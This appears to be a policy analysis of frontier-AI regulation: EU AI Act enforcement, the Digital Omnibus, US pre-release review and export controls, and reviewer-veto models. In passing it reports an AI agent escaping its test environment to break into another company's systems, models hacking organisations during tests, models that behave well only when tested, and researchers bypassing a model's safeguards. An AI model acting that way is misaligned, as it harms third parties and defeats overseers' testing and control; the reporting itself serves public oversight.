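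Model developers have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to make changes and restrict the model's sale. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and notes that a developer can be fined just for refusing to answer an information request. The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, and every reference to the office in the Act means the Commission, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Member governments therefore have no vote on whether to fine a developer.

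Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems once they are on sale. This authority can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. Each state must also name a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess some systems before sale.

### A hiring tool sold in three countries

Suppose a Spanish company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants in January 2028, and employers in Spain, Germany and Poland buy it. The program runs on a frontier model from an American developer. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the Spanish company must control risks such as bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The employers also have duties under the Act.

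Applicants in Poland then complain that the program ranks women below equally qualified men. The Polish authority can ask the Spanish company for its documents, order it to fix the program, fine it and stop sales in Poland. The German and Spanish authorities can do the same in their own countries without waiting for Poland. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, cross-border cases go through a "one-stop shop" led by the authority in the country where the company has its main EU base, which is why Ireland's regulator handles so many large technology firms.

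A Polish sales ban can also extend to other member states. If the problem reaches beyond Poland, the Polish authority must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the Act treats the ban as justified, and the other countries must restrict the program too. If Germany objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified, so Germany can force a review but can't veto the ban.

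The bias may come from the American model, which the Polish authority has no power to change. The authority can still require the Spanish company to correct the rankings or switch to another model. If it can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the office considers relevant. The case could therefore stall for lack of information, even though no other authority has to approve it. The AI Office could order the American developer to act only if the developer had broken the rules for models, and biased rankings in one program might not prove that.

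The rules for employers may also vary by country. The Act allows member states to keep or adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. Poland, for example, could restrict automated ranking more tightly than Spain does, at least for existing employees, though it is less clear whether job applicants count as workers.

### Where the Digital Omnibus moved the line

The AI Office would have a much larger role if the American developer sold its own hiring program. The original Act gave the office powers over systems whose maker also built the underlying model, but did not make those powers explicitly exclusive. The Digital Omnibus on AI, enacted as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made them exclusive and extended them to cases where one company makes the model and another in the same corporate group makes the system. It also gave the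 office sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company makes both the AI model and the system built on it. These include systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide, and systems in products that have their own EU safety laws. Hiring software is not among these exceptions, so the AI Office alone would supervise a developer that made both the model and the software. National authorities would still supervise employers that use the software.

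| Who or what is under supervision | Supervisor | Where a sales ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier model | AI Office | The whole EU |
| A hiring program from an independent company | The authority in each country | That country first, then the EU if nobody objects |
| A hiring program from the model's developer | AI Office | Any national market the office chooses |
| An employer using either program | The authority in the employer's country | Not applicable, but the authority can fine the employer |

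The AI Office must notify the national authority before banning the developer's program in that country, but it doesn't need its consent. If the Polish authority suspects a breach, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The office has four months to say whether it will act and must give reasons if it declines. Poland can no longer take the program off its own market if the AI Office does nothing.

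National courts keep a small role. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection of business premises, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but can't review whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the AI Office's decision.

The new line makes supervision depend on who owns the company. If the American developer bought the Spanish firm, the AI Office would take over supervising the maker of the hiring program from three national authorities, even if the program stayed the same.

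The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties. Those for uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. A program already on sale before its date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. If the Spanish company had launched in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it could have kept selling the same program to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties. Programs intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

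### Late national authorities

Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for 8 of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities, so the figure is a better measure of missed deadlines than of how many countries had no supervision.

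The delay has mattered less than it might have because the high-risk duties do not yet apply, but the Act's bans on certain practices have been in force since February 2025. One prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace, so an employer that uses software to read applicants' feelings in video interviews could already be breaking the law. In a country without a working authority, there may be nobody to enforce the ban. The AI Office cannot normally act against such an employer, because the Omnibus leaves the supervision of most AI users to national authorities.

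At least some national supervision was under way by November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experience with market surveillance and banned practices at an AI Board meeting on November 18. The board, which has one representative from each member state, advises and coordinates but cannot block a case.

### Germany's second layer

Germany divides its national share of enforcement among several authorities. A bill the federal cabinet approved in February 2026 gives most AI supervision to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecommunications, energy and railways. Financial supervision stays with BaFin, the federal financial regulator. Existing product safety authorities, many of which belong to the Länder, keep responsibility for products such as medical devices when these contain AI.

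Data protection adds another set of regulators. Each of the 16 Länder has its own authority for private companies, while a federal commissioner mainly covers federal bodies. If an employer in Munich uses the Spanish hiring program, the Federal Network Agency would check compliance with the AI Act, and Bavaria's data protection authority would check how the employer handles applicants' personal data. An employer in Hamburg would deal with the same federal agency but with Hamburg's data protection authority.

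None of these authorities needs another's approval. Bavaria's office could order the Munich employer to stop processing applicants' data even if the Federal Network Agency found nothing wrong with the program. The employer would then have to stop using the program, at least in its current form. Hamburg's authority might reach a different conclusion about the same software. This arrangement, called concurrent jurisdiction, is likely to duplicate work and produce inconsistent decisions.

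Germany struggled to agree on how to divide enforcement, though the division may be easier to operate. In May 2024 the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities argued that its members should supervise AI because they already had the expertise and independence. The collapse of the governing coalition in November 2024 and an early election then interrupted the work. In a September 2025 draft, the government chose the Federal Network Agency instead and placed the most sensitive uses, such as policing and migration, under an independent chamber inside it. The data protection authorities objected. Germany's delay therefore had domestic causes, and no other EU government could have vetoed its choice.

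### The first months of enforcement

In the spring of 2026, the Commission wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, but it had to rely on the company's cooperation because the AI Office's powers did not begin until August. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access once those powers began, if needed.

In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Commission officials said both companies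 had told them about the incidents before making them public, Euronext reported. The officials were in a better position to know, but their account suggests that the Commission had learned what the companies chose to tell it.

The enforcement powers took effect on August 2. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

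On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, saw the requests as the end of a very cooperative period.

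Most of these requests were apparently about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, and safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission was already in close contact with the others. The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

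OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office had decided that the documents they had provided voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

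The Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. However, the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise when the model attacks another company's live systems. Its case would be stronger if the model was already on sale.

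By early December the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called on it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

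Four months is a short time to judge the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms. It opened its first formal case under that law in December 2023, against X, and took almost two years to impose a fine. The first AI Act requests went out after three weeks. The process has been slow compared with how quickly AI companies release new models, but so far not by the Commission's own standards.

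### Did the Omnibus escape the joint-decision trap?

The joint-decision trap predicts that governments will struggle to change a common policy once they have adopted it. The Omnibus is a useful test of this prediction because it amended the AI Act while member states were still implementing the original.

The speed of the change is evidence against the trap. The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on November 19, 2025. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compiles comments from 21 of the 27 member governments on a compromise text, which were due by February 26, 2026. Negotiators from the Council and Parliament reached a deal ten weeks later, on May 7. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, a little over seven months after the proposal.

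The content also fits poorly with a strong version of the trap, because two of the changes did more than postpone existing duties. Scharpf expected governments to protect their own institutional powers, but they agreed to give the AI Office exclusive control over systems that their own authorities might have supervised. They also agreed to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

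The other reading is that the Omnibus was a **lowest common denominator**, an agreement limited to what the least willing participants would accept. Its most important effect on companies was to delay when rules applied to them. Governments that disagree about how strict a rule should be can often agree to apply it later, since none has to give way on strictness. The delay also suited governments that had not yet set up their authorities.

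The dispute over products supports this reading. Mondaq reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but still disagreed about AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The final text moved machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime to machinery legislation, with the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Falkner and colleagues found that making exceptions and delegating details were among the ways out of the trap in other policy areas. The powers that governments kept also support this reading. They gave up supervision of chatbots and hiring programs from large American developers but kept it for policing, border control and the courts, which most governments guard more closely.

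But a postponement does not always mean that someone blocked a stricter rule. The European Parliament and Council justified the new dates by pointing to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Under the original dates, companies would have had to comply before they knew how to prove compliance, and many countries would have had no authority ready to check. A single government with full control over the law might have postponed the duties too. Showing that the delay was a lowest common denominator would require evidence that most governments wanted earlier dates and gave way to a reluctant minority.

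The default rule, under which the high-risk duties would have started on August 2, also made agreement unusually easy. Most participants preferred some later date, so the winset, the set of proposals that could have replaced the default, was large. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the duties would have started.

The Omnibus is therefore strong evidence that the EU can amend the AI Act quickly when almost everyone dislikes what would happen without an amendment, but much weaker evidence that governments could agree to tighten the Act while the existing rules still suited some of them. A second postponement shortly before December 2027, with standards finished and authorities in place, would support the lowest-common-denominator reading.

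### Lack of consent and lack of staff

Slow enforcement of the AI Act does not appear to result from one authority refusing to let another act. The Act gives governments few chances to block enforcement. The AI Office can question, evaluate or fine a model developer without a vote in the Council, and a national authority can act on its own territory without asking its neighbours. Nothing in the public record since August suggests that a member government has stopped the AI Office from pursuing a case.

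Staffing is a more plausible constraint. The AI Office has other staff besides the 36 people in its evaluation unit, but evaluating even one frontier model is demanding, and developers release new ones every few months. Lawmakers evidently saw the problem, since the Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But both provisions leave the EU's normal budget procedure unchanged, so neither guarantees funding.

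A government that cannot block a fine might still help keep the AI Office short of staff by withholding its consent to the EU budget. Parliament and a qualified majority of governments must agree on the annual budget, and the long-term budget needs unanimous approval in the Council. There is no evidence that any government has deliberately kept the office small. The Omnibus slightly reduces the office's dependence on the budget by letting it recover its investigation costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems it supervises.

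Some of the delay was due to the Act itself, which did not give the Commission the power to fine model developers until August 2026, however many staff it had. The Commission may also be cautious because it is unclear whether the Act covers incidents during testing. More staff would help it investigate, but only the Court of Justice or a new law could settle the legal question.

Where national authorities are missing, the member state itself has failed to act. A government needs no permission from other EU members to name a regulator, so majority voting in the Council would not speed this up. The government may, however, need its own parliament to pass a law, as Germany's did. The Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice for failing to carry out EU law, but such cases often last for years. A new authority also still has to hire people who understand AI.

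## Requiring several approvals before a model is released

No American or EU law requires a developer to get safety approval before releasing a frontier model, though the US government came close to demanding it in June 2026. If legislators did require approval, they would have to decide how many authorities must give it. A second reviewer may catch a danger that the first one missed, but it may also block a safe model.

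### Two kinds of mistake

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a **hierarchy**, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a **polyarchy**, one approval is enough, even if another reviewer has rejected the project. They wrote about economic organisations in general, so applying their comparison to AI is an inference.

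As an invented example, suppose each reviewer approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2, and their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers must both approve, a safe model gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they block 19% of safe models. A dangerous model gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

If either approval is enough, a safe model is blocked only when both reviewers reject it, which happens 1% of the time. But both reviewers also have to reject a dangerous model to stop it. They do so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 36% of dangerous models reach the public.

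| Rule | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 19% | 4% |
| Two reviewers, either is enough | 1% | 36% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Three reviewers, any two are enough | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Adding a veto makes it less likely that a dangerous model is released but more likely that a safe one is blocked. A majority vote among three reviewers makes both mistakes less often than a single reviewer does, because one reviewer's mistake no longer decides the outcome. It still releases more dangerous models than requiring two approvals does, and it needs three reviews. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how many members must agree, given that each evaluation has a cost.

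### When a second veto is worth having

Suppose 95 of 100 models are safe and 5 are dangerous. On average, requiring a second approval blocks 8.55 more safe models and stops 0.8 more dangerous ones. Leaving aside the resources the review uses, the second approval is therefore worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 10.7 times (8.55 / 0.8) as much harm as blocking a safe one.

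A third required approval blocks another 7.7 safe models but stops only 0.16 more dangerous ones, because the first two reviewers have already caught most of the dangerous models. The third approval would be justified only if releasing a dangerous model did at least about 48 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, justifying even the second approval would require a ratio of about 56.

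Two people can therefore agree about how accurate the reviewers are and still disagree about how many vetoes to create. Someone who thinks a bad release could kill thousands of people would accept many wrong blocks to prevent one bad release. Someone who expects a bad release to cause a modest increase in cybercrime, and worries about keeping good tools from the people who defend against it, might want a single reviewer. The harm from a wrong block also depends on how long the block lasts. A developer that can fix its safeguards and apply again loses less than one that must abandon the model.

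### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The 4% figure depends on the reviewers judging independently. Suppose instead that the second reviewer copies the first half the time and makes its own judgment the other half. A dangerous model that gets past the first reviewer then has a much easier time with the second:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

Now 12% of dangerous models get both required approvals, three times as many as before. If the second reviewer always copied the first, 20% would get through, the same as with one reviewer. A second approval adds protection only to the extent that the second reviewer judges independently.

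Copying weakens the protection but also reduces wrong blocks from 19% to 14.5%. The second review still takes time and staff. Reviewers can also share a blind spot that affects only dangerous models. If they agree half the time about dangerous models but judge safe ones independently, the second approval stops half as many extra dangerous models and blocks just as many safe ones. The harm ratio needed to justify a second approval then doubles to about 21.

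Reviewers can miss the same problem without deliberately copying each other. Two agencies may run the same benchmark or rely on the same test results from the developer. A model that recognised a common type of test and behaved well during it would mislead every agency that used that test. Putting reviewers in separate departments does not make them independent. Two teams in one agency might catch more between them than two agencies repeating one test, if one team tested for cyberattacks with outside hackers and the other examined how the developer secures its model weights.

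### Reviews in sequence and in parallel

Suppose three reviews take 30, 60 and 90 days. The developer waits 180 days if they run one after another, but 90 days if they all start together.

Reviewing in sequence saves work because later reviewers never see a model that an earlier one rejected, but it saves little when most models are safe. In the example with 95 safe models and 5 dangerous ones, the second reviewer would still see 86.5 of the 100 models on average, and all of them would wait longer than under parallel review. A later reviewer also knows that an earlier one approved the model and may be tempted to defer to that decision. Parallel review avoids this if the authorities do not share their conclusions until each has decided.

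If the slowest reviewer demands new safeguards at the last minute, the others may have to test the model again, losing some of the time saved. Legislators could limit repeated testing by requiring a new review only of the parts that changed, but that works badly if a small change affects the whole model.

The length of a single review has already been a political issue. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30. Three 30-day reviews would still take 90 days if the agencies carried them out one after another.

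### The anticommons

Several vetoes can also lead to too few releases even when every reviewer judges accurately. In 1998 the law professor Michael Heller asked why many Moscow shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. He found that too many people and public bodies had rights over each shop, and any of them could prevent its use. He called this an **anticommons**. It leads people to underuse a resource, unlike the better-known tragedy of the commons, in which they overuse one because nobody can keep the others out.

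James Buchanan and Yong Yoon turned Heller's idea into a mathematical model in 2000. Their reasoning can also apply to a hypothetical case in which developers plan 100 harmless releases, with values to the developers spread evenly between zero and $100 million. Each authority with a veto can charge a fee for its approval and wants to collect as much as possible. A developer goes ahead with a release if it is worth more than the total fees.

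| Number of authorities | Fee charged by each | Total fee per release | Releases that go ahead | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $50 million | 50 | $2.5 billion |
| 2 | $33 million | $67 million | 33 | $2.2 billion |
| 3 | $25 million | $75 million | 25 | $1.9 billion |

With *n* authorities, each charges 100/(*n* + 1) million dollars, and 100/(*n* + 1) releases go ahead. As *n* grows, developers release fewer models and the authorities collect less in total. When one authority raises its fee, some developers decide not to release their models. The authority considers the fees it loses, but not the fees the other authorities lose or the loss to developers and their customers. A single authority would at least consider all the lost fees.

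Safety regulators can demand tests, documents and delays, though they do not usually try to maximise fees. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will probably be blamed, while few people will notice if a useful model is never released. Each regulator therefore has a reason to ask for one more test, even if the developer has already met similar demands from other regulators.

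The model assumes that every release is harmless, so it cannot show that fewer releases would be bad in reality. Developers may ignore the risks their models impose on other people, in which case some friction could help. But this friction stops the least profitable releases first, and these may not be the most dangerous. A university's free research model might go unreleased while a profitable and risky commercial one went ahead.

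### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, may be the most expensive example of a stopped project. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 and estimated that it would cost about $70 million. The company received a federal construction permit in 1973 and had largely finished the plant by 1984.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require a workable plan for protecting people who lived near a plant. Such plans normally need the help of state and local governments. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, voted 15 to 1 that people could not safely evacuate the county in an accident. It refused to take part in emergency planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the refusal.

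The federal commission allowed low-power tests in 1985. Two years later it changed its rules so that it could license a plant even if local governments would not help with the planning, and in April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power licence. By then the company, which was in serious financial trouble, had agreed with Cuomo to close the plant in return for higher electricity rates. The state's power authority took over the plant for one dollar. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and never operated commercially.

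Federal law gives the commission exclusive authority over nuclear safety, so neither the county nor the state had a formal veto on safety grounds. They nearly had one in practice because federal rules relied on their cooperation. Even after the commission removed that obstacle, the state still regulated the company's electricity rates, and the company could not afford to keep fighting. Counting only legally required approvals can therefore miss an authority whose help a project needs.

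Shoreham fits part of the anticommons argument, because the authorities left a finished plant unused and its cost fell on people who had not made the decision. But the county did not simply ignore that cost, since its own residents paid much of it through their electricity rates. The county also did not repeat the federal review. The commission was best placed to judge the reactor, while local officials knew the roads and the police force, so their judgment was at least partly independent. Because the plant never ran at full power, nobody can know whether the refusal prevented a disaster or wasted a safe plant. The refusal also does not explain most of the increase in the plant's cost, much of which came from design changes and construction problems.

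The timing made the refusal much more expensive. If the county had refused in 1973, the company could have stopped before spending most of the money. A similar problem could arise with frontier AI, because a developer has already paid for training by the time a regulator examines the finished model. Requiring approval before training would waste less money, but reviewers would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. A developer can at least change a blocked model's safeguards, whereas the Long Island company could not move its plant somewhere easier to evacuate.

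### The framework of June 2026

President Trump's June 2 order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), involves many officials in assessing frontier models but gives none of them a veto over releases. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models", but must first consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security design the voluntary framework, consulting the Commerce Department and others.

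Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review framework could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part or the review was too short. A developer that expected a bad result would have the most reason to decline. Voluntary review works best for developers that already want to find problems, unless the government has another way to pressure the rest.

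### The export controls on Fable 5

The Commerce Department showed that it could restrict access to a model after its release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

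The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon and complained that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

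If Anthropic is right, the government blocked a model that was no more dangerous in this respect than others already on sale. Its comparison with other models is a good test of that claim, though the company was judging its own product. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which gives the claim some support.

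The department's legal authority was uncertain too. Rozenshtein thinks it probably used an "is informed" letter, which can immediately require a single company to get an export licence, without public consultation. But it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export when the weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

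On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter granting permission did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

After Commerce's stop order took effect, Anthropic needed the government's permission to bring Fable 5 back, and officials could keep it off the market by doing nothing. A power to stop a model can therefore become an approval requirement without any change in the law.

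The order also harmed people who had no say in it. The think tank CEPA argues that it hurt the cyber defenders it was meant to help and angered Europeans who lost access without warning. To win approval for the model's return, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

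OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The company had planned an open launch but began with a small group of partners at the government's request. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. The administration reportedly cleared a broad release on July 8.

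OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime in practice, so this criticism does not come only from the administration's political opponents.

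The threat probably affected what OpenAI was willing to accept, but it cannot explain all of the company's cooperation. Axios reported on June 26 that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month, so the previews began before the action against Anthropic. The limits on the launch came afterwards. Developers may adjust their plans even if the government rarely uses its power, just as Switzerland's referendums led officials to weaken bills before anyone challenged them.

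### One veto or several

Outsiders cannot check how the government now makes these decisions, because it has not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, a *Lawfare* article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without these answers, it is hard to count the vetoes. For example, if the framework bars sharing, the American government could stop a foreign regulator from doing its own review before release.

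Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of documents the government is withholding in a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. They include a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 messages (27 emails and a Commerce Department letter) telling AI developers which partners the government had cleared for early access. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so the government continued to clear partners well after the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

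The Commerce Department has the clearest legal veto, having issued and later lifted the export controls. Other agencies may have had strong influence. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure "alignment across the US Government". Anthropic also dealt with the Treasury, two White House offices and national security agencies while the administration was developing its approach.

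In Tsebelis's terms this still looks like one veto player, because the president can normally overrule a cabinet secretary or dismiss one who refuses to cooperate. Each agency might have an effective veto if the president routinely waited for all of them to agree. The best evidence for that would be a model that stayed off the market because one agency objected while the others wanted to approve it. No such case is public, though the framework's secrecy would make one hard to detect.

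If there is only one veto player, consulting several agencies does not provide the protection of several independent approvals. The agencies might supply different expertise, but they serve the same president and may rely on the same classified benchmark. Consulting several agencies also does not necessarily cause the delays that the anticommons argument predicts, because the president can settle disputes between them.

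The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use the power to approve or block models to favour friends and punish opponents. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. Giving a second agency a veto could help stop a dangerous model that an official had approved as a favour to a friendly company. It would not protect a company the president wanted to punish, since he or she could still block its model through the first agency.

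Someone else must be able to overturn a wrongful block. The centre proposes judicial review and perhaps an override by Congress. An appeal works like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, because a model that the agency rejects can still be released if the court accepts it. If the court were as accurate as the reviewers in the example and just as independent, the share of safe models blocked would fall from 10% to 1%, but the share of dangerous models released would rise from 20% to 36%. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, so both changes would probably be smaller in practice.

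### Whether the states or the EU hold another veto

No American state requires developers to get its approval before releasing a frontier model, and even New York's registration requirement involves no safety test. A state attorney general could ask a court to halt a particular release, but a judge would have to agree, so states have no veto of their own.

The EU has had a stronger power since August, when its AI Office became able to restrict a model's sale, though developers do not need the office's approval to launch. Two authorities can now cut off a European customer's access to an American developer's model, while an American customer has to worry mainly about one.

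The two authorities' powers differ in reach. The AI Office can remove a model from the EU market, and a developer can usually comply by blocking access from EU countries. Commerce's order applied to foreigners everywhere, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so it could comply only by withdrawing the model worldwide. Another such order would again affect everyone if the developer still couldn't check nationality.

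This limits how much safety the EU's power can add. Suppose the American government and the AI Office each review every American model and are as accurate and independent as the reviewers in the example. American officials wrongly allow 20% of dangerous models, and the AI Office reduces the share that stays on sale in Europe to 4%. That helps against harm to a model's users, such as bad medical advice, but much less against cyberattacks, because an attacker outside Europe could use any model the American officials wrongly allowed to attack a European hospital.

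The protection could be weaker still if the developer is outside both jurisdictions. If each authority could only keep the model out of its own market, 36% of dangerous models would be on sale in at least one of the two markets. Two vetoes of this kind would protect against cross-border harm no better than requiring approval from only one authority, whichever it is.

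## Default rules: what happens when authorities do not act or agree

Two authorities that each hold a veto can keep dangerous models off the market or on it, depending on the default rule, which Scharpf called the default condition.

When both reviewers in the earlier example had to approve a model before its release, they let through 4% of dangerous models and blocked 19% of safe ones. If a model instead stays on the market until both agree to remove it, 36% of dangerous models remain on sale and the reviewers remove only 1% of safe ones. In both cases, the reviewers are equally accurate and either one can prevent a change.

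### Four defaults for one review

Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model and an agency has 60 days to review it. Legislators could choose any of these defaults:

- **Release unless stopped:** the developer can release the model at once, and the agency must act to remove it. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models this way.
- **No release until approved:** the model stays off the market for as long as the review takes.
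- **Deemed approval:** the developer waits 60 days and can then release the model if the agency has not refused.
- **Deemed refusal:** if the agency has not approved the model by day 60, the law treats the application as rejected.

The choice matters most when the agency is short of staff. Suppose developers submit 12 models a year and one agency can review only 8 of them. It makes the same mistakes as one of the reviewers above, and safe and dangerous models are equally likely to miss out on a review. These are the results for one year's models after the 60 days have passed:

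| Default | The 4 models without a review | Safe models off the market | Dangerous models on the market | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless stopped | On sale from the start | 7% | 47% | The developer |
| No release until approved | Still waiting | 40% | 13% | Opponents of the release, and rivals already on sale |
| Deemed approval | On sale after 60 days | 7% | 47% | The developer, if the delay lasts past day 60 |
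| Deemed refusal | Rejected | 40% | 13% | Opponents of the release, and rivals already on sale |

A fully staffed agency would block 10% of safe models and let through 20% of dangerous ones under any of these rules. The staff shortage therefore harms the public under two of the defaults, and developers and their customers under the other two. The agency could reduce the harm by reviewing the riskiest-looking models first.

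Deemed approval produces the same totals as release unless stopped, but it gives the agency 60 days in which nobody outside the company can use the model. This delay matters most for open models, because a stop order cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

If no model can go on sale without approval, the queue grows by 4 models a year. After three years, 12 models are waiting, and a new one waits 18 months for its review to begin. Deemed refusal clears the queue and gives the developer a decision to challenge in court, but developers who have done nothing wrong will probably apply again and refill the queue.

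Each default also affects how developers and officials behave while a decision is pending. Under deemed approval, a developer could answer questions slowly until the deadline passes, so the law would need to suspend the deadline while information is missing. An agency about to miss the deadline might refuse a model to avoid an automatic release. Where approval has no deadline, an official who fears blame can wait indefinitely without having to defend a refusal.

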